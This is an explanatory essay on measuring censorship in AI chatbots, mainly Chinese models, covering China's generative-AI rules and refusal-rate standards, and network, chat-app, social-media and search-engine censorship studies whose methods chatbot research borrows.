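# Measuring censorship and information control in AI chatbot outputs

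## What counts as censorship in a chatbot's answer

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Like search engines, chatbots can withhold information. A chatbot may refuse to discuss a subject, its answer may disappear from the screen halfway through, or it may give a fluent answer that leaves out awkward facts. Since about 2023, researchers in political science and computer security have been trying to detect and count these cases. Most of their work concerns China, where companies are legally responsible for what their chatbots write. American companies also restrict some subjects under their own policies.

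Researchers have to define a gap in a chatbot's answers before they can count gaps. A chatbot may give a poor answer about a Chinese dissident because of a government rule or a company policy, or because the model has learned very little about that person.

### From question to answer

A user might ask a chatbot, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" That month the Chinese army put down weeks of student-led protest in Beijing, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands, and the government has suppressed discussion of the crackdown ever since. A chatbot produces its answer in several stages, and information can be lost at any of them.

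The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a very large set of numerical parameters used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, describes how developers first train the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well, and how the finished chatbot writes its answers by predicting one token after another. If the training text contained nothing about the killings, the model has no information about them to use. Chinese web pages hold little about them because censors have spent decades deleting such material, and a developer may deliberately remove more. A draft Chinese standard for training data, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence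 Pre-Training* (CSET is a research center at Georgetown University), treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. Some objectionable material still gets through, and Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to remove all of it at this scale.

Post-training comes next and teaches the model how to answer and what to decline. Developers show it examples of instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answer they prefer. The model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions at this stage. The same methods can teach it to refuse the Tiananmen question, or to answer with the government's version of events.

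The company that runs the chatbot can also add a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions placed before the user's words in every conversation. A single instruction to avoid Chinese politics may be enough to change the answer. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and the company can remove it at any time.

Filters are software separate from the model. An input filter checks the question, either against a list of keywords or with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. If "Tiananmen" and "1989" trigger the filter, the question never reaches the model and the user gets a stock message. An output filter checks the answer. Since a chatbot displays text while the model is still writing it, a user may read two paragraphs about soldiers and tanks and then see an error message replace them. Ablove and colleagues recorded such replacements in working Chinese services.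 Checking the whole answer before showing any of it is safer for the company but keeps the user waiting.

If the service searches the web before answering, the search results can also omit information. A search engine that operates under Chinese rules returns pages that leave out the killings, and the model then writes its answer from those pages.

Last, the app itself controls what the user sees and can do next. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (Yu, early 2024) describes keyword filters that forced users to restart the conversation. Sending the same question through an API, the programming interface that developers use, bypasses the app and perhaps some of the filters. If users run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own computer, they bypass all of the company's filters, and only the effects of training remain.

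Yu used this difference as a test, putting the same questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and on the companies' own Chinese sites. Asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law, the Hugging Face version of the model Baichuan described political interference in the legal system. The version on the company's site wrote that Chinese courts exercise their powers without interference from anyone. So the result can depend on where a researcher asks the question. But the comparison can't show whether training or filters caused the difference, because the two versions may have differed in both.

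Ablove and colleagues argue that several layers of control are used because post-training alone is too unreliable to satisfy a strictly enforced law. A model's word choice is partly random, users find phrasings that get around the training, and even a harmless question can lead to forbidden content. Filters catch some of the content that post-training fails to prevent.

### Refusals, deflections, omissions and official framing

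A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to give any substantive answer. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a typical one from the Chinese model ChatGLM: "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information." Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count because models use a small number of stock phrases for them.

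A chatbot deflects when it avoids a request without openly declining it. For example, it might respond to the Tiananmen question by suggesting that the user consult official publications on modern Chinese history.

An omission is a fluent answer that leaves out facts a complete answer would contain. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model wrote a paragraph about managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the national system that blocks foreign websites.

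Official framing advances a government's account of a subject against the documented record, as Baichuan's answer about independent courts did.

Answers often fit more than one of these descriptions. The reply about internet management also praised the rules for creating a clean online space, so it was official framing as well as omission. Another Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as one, reminded the user that everyone must obey the law, and asked for more context. Pan and Xu call this "refutation" because it disputes the question, but it could also count as official framing followed by a deflection. Two research teams can therefore report different totals for each category from the same answers, even when they agree about what the answers contain.

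Errors are harder to classify. A Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, was a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This could have happened without anyone ordering it, because language models regularly invent facts when they have little training text on a subject, and they state them as confidently as everything else. Pan and Xu nevertheless count a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it withholds the correct information and makes it harder to obtain. That fairly describes the effect on the reader, but such an answer is weak evidence of intent, since the non-Chinese models in their study also got between 6 and 10 percent of answers completely wrong.

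A model that returns nothing useful about a minor dissident may simply lack the information, which can be mistaken for censorship. One check is to ask again in another language or through another interface. If the facts then appear, the model had them. Another is to ask a control question, one that censorship should not affect, about an equally obscure person from somewhere else. If the model fails on both people, it may just be a weak model. Even if the model does lack the information, censorship may still be the cause, because censors may have deleted the source material years before anyone trained the model. Pan and Xu note that material on protests, for instance, is largely absent from Chinese online text.

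### A narrow definition and a wide one

Pan and Xu define censorship as "the selective exclusion of information," then narrow it to restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under regulatory pressure. This fits Chinese censorship, in which the state has long left most of the deleting to platforms and punished those that fall short.

Under this definition, a Chinese company is censoring its chatbot if it installs a filter or trains the model to refuse in order to satisfy the regulator. An American company's decision to keep its chatbot away from election questions doesn't count unless a government required it, though whether such policies should be called censorship is disputed. Gaps that a model inherits from censored web pages are a borderline case. Pan and Xu treat them as a rival explanation for their results but acknowledge that the state helped create them.

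The narrow definition is hard to apply because a chatbot's answer doesn't show who ordered information to be withheld. Pan and Xu found much higher refusal rates in Chinese models than in others, but warn that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the difference. To call an answer censorship in this narrow sense, a researcher needs evidence from outside the chatbot, such as a law or a company document.

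Under the wide definition, an answer is censored if a reader could learn less from it than is on the record, whatever the reason. The cause may be company policy, gaps in the training text, or propaganda that crowds out the facts. A researcher can apply this definition with only the answers and a good reference account. But it is too broad, because every short answer leaves out nearly everything, and someone has to decide which facts should have been included. So it helps to call the whole range of practices "information control" and to keep "censorship" for selective exclusion.

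The two definitions differ most clearly when applied to open-weight models. Suppose someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and it refuses to answer the Tiananmen question. No Chinese rule covers a private user in Brazil. The refusal is left over from compliance in China, but the user gets no more information from the model than a user in Shanghai would.

### Why partial restrictions can work

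The user in Brazil can look the subject up elsewhere in a minute, but the refusal may still matter. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has given the best-known argument for why. Her book *Censored*, on the Chinese internet, separates three methods of censorship. Fear deters people with punishment, flooding buries unwelcome information under other material, and friction makes information take more time, money or effort to reach.

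Friction leaves the information available. *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a report from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), describes it as a tax on information, made up of small inconveniences that are easy to explain away. For example, a page loads slowly or a link is dead, and the reader moves on to something else. Roberts told the political scientist Henry Farrell, in the interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding redirect people without making it obvious that censorship has affected them.

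Gaps in the firewall therefore suit the Chinese government. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts points out that a country with foreign trade and academic exchange can't seal itself off without harming both, and that Beijing needs information from local governments. Censorship that acts as a tax, making information harder to reach, lets determined people through but still deters nearly everyone else.

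A 2015 survey of urban Chinese residents, which Roberts analyzes in her book, gives an idea of how well this works. The figures appear in *Северная Корея и Китай в действии, в РФ*, a thread on a forum about getting around internet blocks. Sixty percent of respondents had used the internet, and 52 percent of those users knew that the Great Firewall existed and that there were ways past it. Only 5 percent of all respondents had ever gone past it, or about one in six of those who knew they could.

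Roberts's review article *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) lists awareness of censorship as one of the things people need in order to resist it, along with a reason to look for the information and the means to reach it. For chatbots, this suggests that refusals may be the less effective kind of control, because a user who gets one learns that there is something to look for. A pleasant paragraph about the history and architecture of Tiananmen Square gives no such hint, and most readers would have no reason to check it. This is an inference from Roberts's theory that experiments on chatbot users would need to confirm. If it is right, a study that counts only refusals will miss the most effective forms of withholding.

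### China's 2023 rules for generative AI

China's main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued it in July 2023, and it took effect on August 15. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an English text under the same title (2023).

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars them from producing content that the law prohibits, including incitement to subversion and separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The prohibited content also includes "harming the nation's image," a phrase broad enough to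 cover many accurate accounts of history.

Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of the content, so a company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the model generated it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report to the authorities. The law therefore calls for action in both the filters and the training. Article 20 lets the regulator have "technical measures" taken against foreign services that break the rules.

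Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator before launch. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), calls this a "dual filing", in which the algorithm is filed with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI service with its provincial office. Apps that merely call a model someone else has filed need only register locally. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yu counted 40 approvals in early 2024.

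The regulator also follows up after launch. Pan and Xu cite its own account of an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. BaiChuan gave up questionable data sources, and other companies, including the security firm 360, improved the software they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### How the Chinese state measures refusals

The Interim Measures contain no numbers. Those come from GB/T 45654-2025, a technical standard that the Chinese authorities issued on April 25, 2025 and that has been in force since November 1, 2025. It grew out of a lower-ranking technical document from February 2024, which already had sections on refusal questions, according to the contents list in CSET's translation. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) contains the full text of the current standard in English.

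The standard's basic rule on refusals is that a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer everything else. To test this, the provider builds one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another of questions that it should not. A third bank tests answers against a list of 31 risks, and the first items on that list closely follow Article 4.

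| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Content of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the 300 questions in the first test and no more than 15 of the 300 in the second. Testers judge the refusals by hand. They check the content of the answers once by hand and once with software, and the model must reach 90 percent both times. Providers must update all three banks at least once a month. They also need a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly.

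The figures have less legal force than they appear to. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), the catalog entry, lists the standard as recommended, which is what the "T" in GB/T means. The main text sets the 90 percent mark for the content of answers, but the sizes of the question banks and the two pass marks for refusals appear only in an appendix headed "for Reference." A company would still be unwise to ignore these figures, since the standard, according to its introduction, supports the filing and registration of services. The drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies that take the test also helped to write it.

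The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs," with at least 20 questions on each. A chatbot that refuses every question about China will therefore fail. The standard gives topics and quantities but no questions, so it doesn't establish which bank the Tiananmen question belongs in. A provider could plausibly put a neutral question about Chinese history in the bank of questions to answer and a question about the killings in the bank of questions to refuse.

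The test for unnecessary refusals records only whether the model answered, so an answer passes even if it leaves out the main facts or repeats the official account. The content test penalizes answers that harm the national image, which gives companies a reason to train models to answer in these ways. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't rely on an output filter to pass the content test. When outsiders test a Chinese chatbot, a low refusal rate on questions about China is therefore weak evidence of openness, since the regulator itself requires a low rate.

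## How censorship of networks, platforms and search engines is measured

Outsiders were testing Chinese censorship long before chatbots existed, first on websites and then on chat apps, social media and search engines. Chatbot researchers have borrowed most of their methods from this work. The basic procedure is to try something that may be forbidden and something similar that should be allowed, then work out whether censorship explains any difference in the results. The last step is the hardest, because websites also break down, messages get lost and people delete their own posts.

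### Requesting a website from two places

When someone opens a website, the browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It then connects to that address. If the site uses encryption, the browser and the server next set up the encryption, and the browser's first message in this step usually contains the site's name in readable form. The browser requests the page only after these steps.

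A censor can interfere with any of these steps. A DNS server can return a false address, or equipment along the route can cut the connection when it detects a banned name. Some countries send a block page, a notice that the site is forbidden.

To detect interference, researchers try to load a set of websites, called a test list, from at least two places on the internet, called vantage points. One is inside the country being studied, and the other, the control, is on a network that researchers believe to be uncensored. A site that fails to load from both is probably offline. If a site loads only from the control, censorship is a possible explanation.

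The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit founded in 2012, does this on the largest scale. Volunteers run its app on their phones and computers, and the app follows the steps above for each site on the list while a control server elsewhere does the same. OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* reports more than 3 billion measurements so far from 245 countries and territories.

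OONI's *Web Connectivity* gives the rules for comparing the two sets of results. If the DNS answers differ, the software reports possible DNS blocking. If the volunteer's device can't open a connection, the software reports possible blocking of the address. If the connection opens but the page request fails, or the two pages differ in length, headers and title, the software reports possible blocking of the page.

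These mismatches can occur without censorship. Large websites keep servers in many places, so users in two countries may correctly receive different addresses. Some sites show different pages in different countries, and some volunteers have bad connections. OONI therefore calls most mismatches "anomalies" and uses "confirmed" only when the software recognizes a block page or an address associated with censorship.

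Even a confirmed block may be attributed to the wrong country. OONI's guide to its data describes a test in Australia that showed the BBC's website as blocked. The test had detected a real Russian block, because the volunteer's computer was using a Russian provider's DNS server.

The main remedy is to repeat the measurement. A site that fails in the same way every time on the same network is probably blocked, while a single failure among many successes is probably a fault. OONI does not specify how many measurements are enough. Its newer software scores the strength of the evidence for each result, but OONI's *User guide* warns that a score of 0.9 "is not a calibrated probability", so it should not be read as a 90 percent chance of censorship.

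### What different failures look like

OONI's *Abortion Access Denied* shows how much the strength of evidence for blocking can vary. It examines access to Women on Web, a nonprofit that helps people obtain abortion pills by mail. Using measurements from November 2025 to April 2026, it reports signs of blocking in Iran, Türkiye, the Philippines, South Korea, Spain, Kuwait and Argentina.

The evidence from Iran is about as strong as such evidence can be, because DNS servers on most of the tested networks returned private addresses that host the government's block page. In South Korea there was no block page. The DNS answer was correct and the connection opened normally, but it was reset immediately after the browser sent the message naming the site. OONI rules out a temporary network fault because the connection had already opened, and it observed the same pattern on most of the networks tested.

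The cause in Argentina is much less clear. Connections on two networks timed out from mid-December to mid-January, and OONI could not tell whether someone had blocked the site on purpose or by accident while blocking something else. Corporate firewalls caused the blocking seen in Poland, Kenya, Pakistan and Georgia. A test run from an office behind one of those firewalls would have shown a real block, but the country's internet providers would not have imposed it.

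A country's absence from such a report is weak evidence that its networks are open. According to OONI's *Italy Blocks Reproductive Health Websites* (2026), at least six Italian providers began blocking Women on Web in mid-February 2026 by returning false DNS answers. The seven-country study covered that time but did not list Italy.

Block pages, the clearest evidence of censorship, are becoming less common. OONI finds that as more of the web uses encryption, governments increasingly interrupt the encrypted connection, and users see a generic error where they might once have seen a block page. Some governments also slow a service down without cutting it off, a form of the friction that Roberts described.

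### Comparing a harmless request with a forbidden one

Researchers can detect that a site is unavailable by comparing two places, but the comparison can't show which words caused the problem. To identify those words, they vary the request while keeping the place fixed.

*Ignoring the Great Firewall of China* describes a test that Clayton, Murdoch and Watson, three computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, ran in May 2006. They requested an ordinary page from a web server in China, and it arrived normally. When they repeated the request with "?falun" added to the address, the connection broke off at once. "Falun" is part of the name of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

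The connection broke off because both computers had received reset packets, which tell a machine to close a connection. A server may send resets for ordinary reasons, so the researchers had to find out where these came from. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one. When packets reached Cambridge, the counter was at 39 on those from the Chinese server and at 47 on the resets. If both had started from the same number, the resets came from a device eight steps closer to Cambridge than the server was, which placed it inside a Chinese provider's network. The team then set both computers to ignore resets, and the page came through.

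They also found that after a forbidden request, the firewall kept cutting connections between the same two computers for about 20 minutes on average, even when the new requests were harmless. A researcher who tested a list of words without waiting between them could therefore have recorded harmless words as banned.

In *ConceptDoppler*, Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) sent the word "FALUN" to Yahoo's Chinese site until they received a reset. They then waited and sent "TEST", a word they knew was harmless, until they got a normal page, before trying "FALUN" again. Over 72 hours, they found that more than a quarter of the forbidden requests got through at some times of day, possibly when traffic was heavy.

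The result also depended on the route. Of the 296 Chinese servers tested, 84 (28.3 percent) were on routes where the firewall did not filter the word at all. A single request therefore cannot establish whether its content is banned, because a banned word can get through and a request with nothing objectionable in it can fail.

Both precautions also apply to chatbots. Ablove and colleagues open a new chat for every question, so an earlier sensitive question can't affect the next answer, and they run each test five times.

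### Choosing where to test from

The firewall inspected traffic in both directions, so the Cambridge team could work from England without any risk of breaking Chinese law. Testing from abroad also makes very large tests possible, since researchers don't need to recruit volunteers in China.

*How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFWatch, which uses this property to monitor false DNS answers. GFWatch sends DNS queries from the United States to two computers in China that belong to the researchers and cannot answer such queries, so any answer that comes back must be forged. This control is unusually clean because the correct result is no answer, so the researchers do not have to judge whether two answers differ enough to be suspicious.

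The system tests each name at least three times a day because packets get lost and the firewall misses some requests when it is busy. It then repeats the successful tests from inside China to check that people there encounter the same blocks.

*Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes GFWeb, a later system that also tests web connections. It found about 1,000 domains that set off the filter for encrypted traffic only when the request came from inside China, so a study conducted entirely from abroad would have classified them as open to encrypted connections. One was the site of the Tor Project, which makes software for getting around censorship.

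GFWeb also showed that the aftereffects of a block can mislead researchers. If the firewall keeps sending forged resets, the next harmless site looks censored. Sometimes the firewall instead silently drops all further traffic for up to 350 seconds, and software that looks for forged packets may then count a censored site as accessible.

Some of the interference came from the two Chinese cloud companies that hosted the team's computers, not from the Great Firewall. The companies redirected requests for unregistered websites, even the harmless example.com, to warning pages. Hoang and Feamster do not treat this as state censorship, because the companies were enforcing a licensing rule that applies regardless of a site's content. But the government made the rule, so a researcher who counted every state-mandated restriction would get a very different total.

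Censored Planet, another standing project, tests many countries remotely. Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai explain its two main tools in *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit*. One compares answers from DNS servers around the world with those from trusted servers. The other sends requests to ordinary web servers in the country under study, naming websites that those servers don't host. If the response to a sensitive name differs from the response to a harmless one, a filter on the route may be responsible.

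Riedler and colleagues used a similar technique to recheck about 20 million OONI measurements from September 2024 to February 2025. When a volunteer's test had found an anomaly, they looked for a server on the same network and tested the same website from there. Before this check, France and Brazil were among the top three countries by number of anomalies, while Kazakhstan, which blocks far more political content, was 25th. Raw counts depend partly on how many volunteers a country has. After the check, Iran, Russia and China had the longest lists of blocked sites, and France had fallen to 13th.

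The new ranking is more plausible, but the researchers judged it partly by its agreement with Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. This check gives a method little credit for finding unexpected censorship in a country with a good rating. The United States stayed in the top ten, which Riedler and colleagues attribute mainly to remaining false alarms.

They also found Russian block pages for 3,695 domains in tests of networks in Kyrgyzstan, probably because some Kyrgyz traffic passes through Russia on its way to the rest of the world. Kyrgyz users may therefore be subject to Russian censorship that their own government never ordered, much like the user in Brazil with a Chinese model.

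### Deciding what to test

A test can only find blocks on addresses that are in its test list. The standard lists come from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that studies digital censorship and surveillance. They include a global list of internationally relevant sites and a separate list for each country. People who know the subject have to keep the lists up to date. Before the Women on Web study, OONI added alternative addresses that Women on Web had set up to get around blocks, and found that South Korea was blocking some of those too.

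Crandall and colleagues tried to find unknown keywords more systematically. They started with 12 concepts they thought might lead to banned terms, including the 1989 protests, Taiwan and Germany. For each concept, they picked the 2,500 most closely related terms from the Chinese Wikipedia using latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that roughly treats terms as related if they appear in similar sets of articles. They then sent every term through the firewall.

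The method uncovered 122 banned keywords, after the researchers removed 56 false alarms by hand. Only four of 2,500 randomly chosen control terms were banned, while the best starting concepts each produced more than a dozen banned terms. The method was clearly better than guessing, but it also found terms that an expert would probably not have listed, such as "conversion rate" and the name of a geological federation.

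Between April and December 2020, GFWatch tested 534 million domains, drawn from the official registers of domain names and lists of popular sites. China's Great Firewall returned false DNS answers for about 311,000 of them. Hoang and colleagues grouped the domains that shared a blocking rule and found that only 1.3 percent of the groups' base domains ranked among the 100,000 most popular sites.

To find those rules, they added random characters before and after each blocked name, with and without a dot, and tested which versions were still blocked. Suppose the firewall blocks example.com. If it also blocks abc.example.com, the rule covers the site's subdomains, as one would expect. If it also blocks abcexample.com, the rule catches unrelated sites whose names end in the same letters. The shortest string that still triggers the firewall is the likely rule.

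About 41,000 of the domains were blocked by accident in this way. For example, mentorproject.org was inaccessible because its name contains "torproject.org". A block is therefore not always evidence of political intent. Hoang and Feamster later found that the firewall's operators had corrected the problem.

A leak has since shown that the standard lists miss many censored domains. In September 2025, internal files from Geedge Networks, a company that builds censorship systems for China and other governments, became public. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million domains from the files and tested them from five locations. Of the domains they found to be censored, 93.7 percent were on neither the Citizen Lab lists nor Tranco, a widely used ranking of popular sites. Researchers therefore can't use those lists to estimate the total number of blocked sites.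 The lists may miss a smaller share of what matters to readers, because many people may never visit the missing domains.

Similarly, a chatbot study with 100 or 200 political questions can compare how different models handle those questions, but it can't estimate what share of all possible questions a model would refuse.

### Finding the keywords in chat apps

Chat apps let researchers see complete blocklists. TOM-Skype was the version of Skype that most people in China used, and Ablove and colleagues note that it did most of its filtering on the user's device. The app therefore had to contain the list of forbidden words. In 2011 Jeffrey Knockel, Jedidiah Crandall and Jared Saia analyzed the program, worked out how it decrypted the list, and read the keywords. They found that the app also reported some messages to a company server, so it monitored users as well as censoring them.

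A keyword list extracted from an app avoids most of the problems of testing from outside. Researchers don't have to guess which words to try, and a bad connection can't create a false entry. But the list only shows what the software is supposed to do. A keyword may be out of date or apply only to certain versions of the app, so it's still worth sending some test messages.

WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, filters messages on its own servers, where researchers can't see the list of blocked words. In 2016 Lotus Ruan, Knockel and colleagues at the Citizen Lab used sample testing. They sent messages containing suspect words between accounts they controlled and recorded which messages arrived. The app didn't notify the sender when it blocked a message, so the researchers had to check the receiving account.

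The comparison was between types of account. WeChat applied its keyword filter to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, even if the user later switched to a foreign number. Accounts registered abroad could exchange the same words. The relevant vantage point was therefore the account's history, and traveling to another country would not have changed the result.

Ruan and colleagues also found that the filter often blocked combinations of words. A message might arrive if it contained any one of three words but disappear if it contained all three. To isolate a combination, a researcher removes one piece of the blocked message and sends the rest. The piece stays out if the message is still blocked and goes back in if the message arrives. Once the researcher has tested every piece this way, the remaining pieces form a minimal combination, meaning that removing any one of them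 would let the message through.

Suppose WeChat blocks the sentence "The lawyer's wife went to Beijing on Tuesday to ask about the arrest." It still blocks the message without "on Tuesday" and without "wife," but lets it through without "lawyer," "Beijing" or "arrest." The combination of those three words therefore triggers the block. Testing each word separately would miss this censorship, because none of them is blocked on its own.

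For a long text, testers can find a banned word faster by halving the message than by removing pieces one at a time. They send one half and, if the filter blocks it, discard the other. About ten rounds narrow a 1,000-character text to the location of a single banned word, since 2^10 is 1,024. Combinations of words take more tests, because the necessary words may be in different halves, neither of which will trigger the filter alone.

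This procedure depends on the filter treating the same message the same way each time. If messages sometimes get lost, a researcher may wrongly conclude that a removed word was essential, so they need to repeat each important step.

### Deleted posts and the collective-action finding

Social media companies often remove posts after they appear. Researchers who collect posts later see only those that were left up, so the main problem is saving posts before they are removed.

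The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published the best-known solution in 2013. Pan later studied chatbots with Xu, and Roberts wrote *Censored*. In the first half of 2011, their software collected posts on 85 subjects of varying political sensitivity from 1,382 Chinese social media sites. It saved each post soon after publication, then checked repeatedly whether the post was still online. Censors made many of the deletions by hand and took up to a day, so the software had time to save posts before they were removed.

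About 13 percent of the posts disappeared. To find out what distinguished them, King, Pan and Roberts looked for sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. They then compared the deletion rate during each burst with the usual rate for the same subject, to control for subjects that always had high deletion rates.

Censors deleted far more posts during bursts of discussion about protests and other events that could bring crowds together. The deletion rate changed much less when an unpopular policy caused the burst, even though many of those posts harshly criticized the government. During the protest-related bursts, censors deleted posts that supported the government at about the same rate as posts that opposed it. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that censors mainly aimed to prevent collective action, meaning people organizing outside the state's control, and often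 tolerated criticism alone. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, with high deletion rates.

One of their examples had little to do with political opinion. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, a rumor spread in China that iodized salt protected people from radiation, and crowds rushed to buy it. Censors deleted many posts about the salt. The deletions make sense if the censors were worried about crowds, but not if they were suppressing criticism.

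The study had two important weaknesses. Posts about protests may have differed from other posts in ways that the researchers didn't measure. Some websites also reviewed posts before publishing them, so the posts they rejected never entered the sample.

The three researchers addressed both in an experiment published in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts. They varied whether a post concerned a collective-action event and whether it supported or criticized the government. They assigned the posts at random, which made it unlikely that some other difference between the posts explained the result. Because they had submitted the posts themselves, they also knew about those that never appeared.

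Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made no clear difference. Automatic review was common and held back posts praising the government as well as posts criticizing it, presumably because both used the same keywords.

The team also set up its own social media site in China, using commercially available software, and asked the supplier's support staff how to censor it. The team learned which tools site managers had, but needed the experiment to find out how managers of other sites used them.

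Together the two studies are strong evidence about Chinese social media in the early 2010s. The experiment supports a causal conclusion, and the larger collection shows that the pattern wasn't limited to posts the researchers had written. But controls on Chinese social media have tightened since then, so censors may now tolerate less criticism. The finding also may not apply to chatbots, where a single user asks a question and there may be no audience to mobilize, so researchers have had to test it separately on language models.

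### Comparing search results

A search engine can censor a page by leaving it out of its results, even though the page is still online. Researchers detect this by sending the same query to different engines, or to the same engine from different regions, and comparing the results.

Search engines often return different results for the same query, and the cause is hard to determine. The engines may have indexed different pages, rank them differently, or adjust results to the user's location. As with control questions, a difference is better evidence of censorship if it appears for political names but not for equally obscure names of other kinds.

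An empty results page is also ambiguous, because there may be nothing to find. Researchers can get around this by searching for pages that contain either the suspect term or a very common word. Such a search should always return something, so an empty page suggests that the engine rejected the query because of the suspect term.

In 2023 Knockel, Ken Kato and Emile Dirks of the Citizen Lab published a comparison of eight search services available in China, including Baidu, Microsoft's Bing, the social network Weibo and the video app Douyin. They found more than 60,000 rules for censoring searches. Some rules imposed what they called hard censorship, in which a query returns no results. Others imposed soft censorship, in which a query returns results only from approved sources, such as government websites and state media.

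Soft censorship is difficult for a user to notice because the page is full of relevant results, each of which may be a genuine article. To detect it, a researcher has to check where the results come from. If a query about a disputed event returns only approved websites, while similar queries return a normal mixture, the search engine has probably restricted the results for that query.

The number of rules was also a poor guide to their effect. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. One rule that matches a common name can restrict more searches than a hundred rules that each match a long, rare phrase. Similarly, the number of questions a chatbot refuses may be less informative than how often people ask them.

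Hard censorship corresponds fairly closely to a chatbot's refusal, and soft censorship to an answer with official framing. A chatbot that searches the web can inherit either kind.

In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, Ahmed and Knockel apply the regional comparison to chatbots by asking the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. Mainland China mostly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones, so the wording stays the same but the answers may draw on text from places with different censorship rules. They also include control questions on subjects with no history of censorship in China, and ask each question ten times.

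### The older methods and their chatbot versions

The last column of the table gives the chatbot test that is most similar to each method. The similarity is only partial because generated text creates its own difficulties.

| Method | Comparison point | Main source of false alarms | Corresponding chatbot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting websites from inside and outside a country | The same site from an uncensored network | Network faults, and sites that differ by country | Asking Chinese and non-Chinese models the same questions, as Pan and Xu did |
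| Sending forbidden and harmless words over the same route | A harmless word sent to the same server | Blocking that continues after an earlier forbidden word | Adding control questions and opening a new chat for each question |
| Extracting a keyword list from an app | Test messages that check whether the listed words are really blocked | Outdated or inactive keywords | Examining the data a chatbot service sends to the user's device, as Ablove and colleagues did |
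| Sending sample messages on WeChat | The same message between accounts registered abroad | Lost messages | Removing or replacing parts of a question until the chatbot answers it |
| Saving social media posts before deletion | The saved copy of the post | Users who delete their own posts | Recording an answer as it appears, before a filter can remove it |
| Submitting randomized posts | Posts with a different subject or opinion | Keywords that trigger review by accident | Paired prompts that differ in one detail |
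| Comparing search results | The same query on another engine or in another region | Differences in indexing and ranking | Asking the same question in two scripts, as Ahmed and Knockel propose |

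## How a generated answer differs from a blocked page

A web page exists before anyone requests it, but a chatbot writes its answer only after a user asks, and it may write a different one for the next user. This makes it harder to tell what is missing from an answer and to count such omissions.

### Nothing to compare the answer with

A researcher can open a blocked website from another country, but a sentence missing from a chatbot's answer was usually never written. So the researcher has to find a substitute for the uncensored version, unless an output filter deleted the answer after the service had sent it.

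Researchers usually use another model's answer as the baseline instead, but models differ in many ways unrelated to censorship. Excluding refusals, Pan and Xu found that answers from the Chinese model ChatGLM averaged 447 characters, compared with at least 965 for GPT-4o and 318 for Llama 2, both American models. ChatGLM seems to omit about half the content if GPT-4o is the baseline, but it seems unusually thorough if Llama 2 is.

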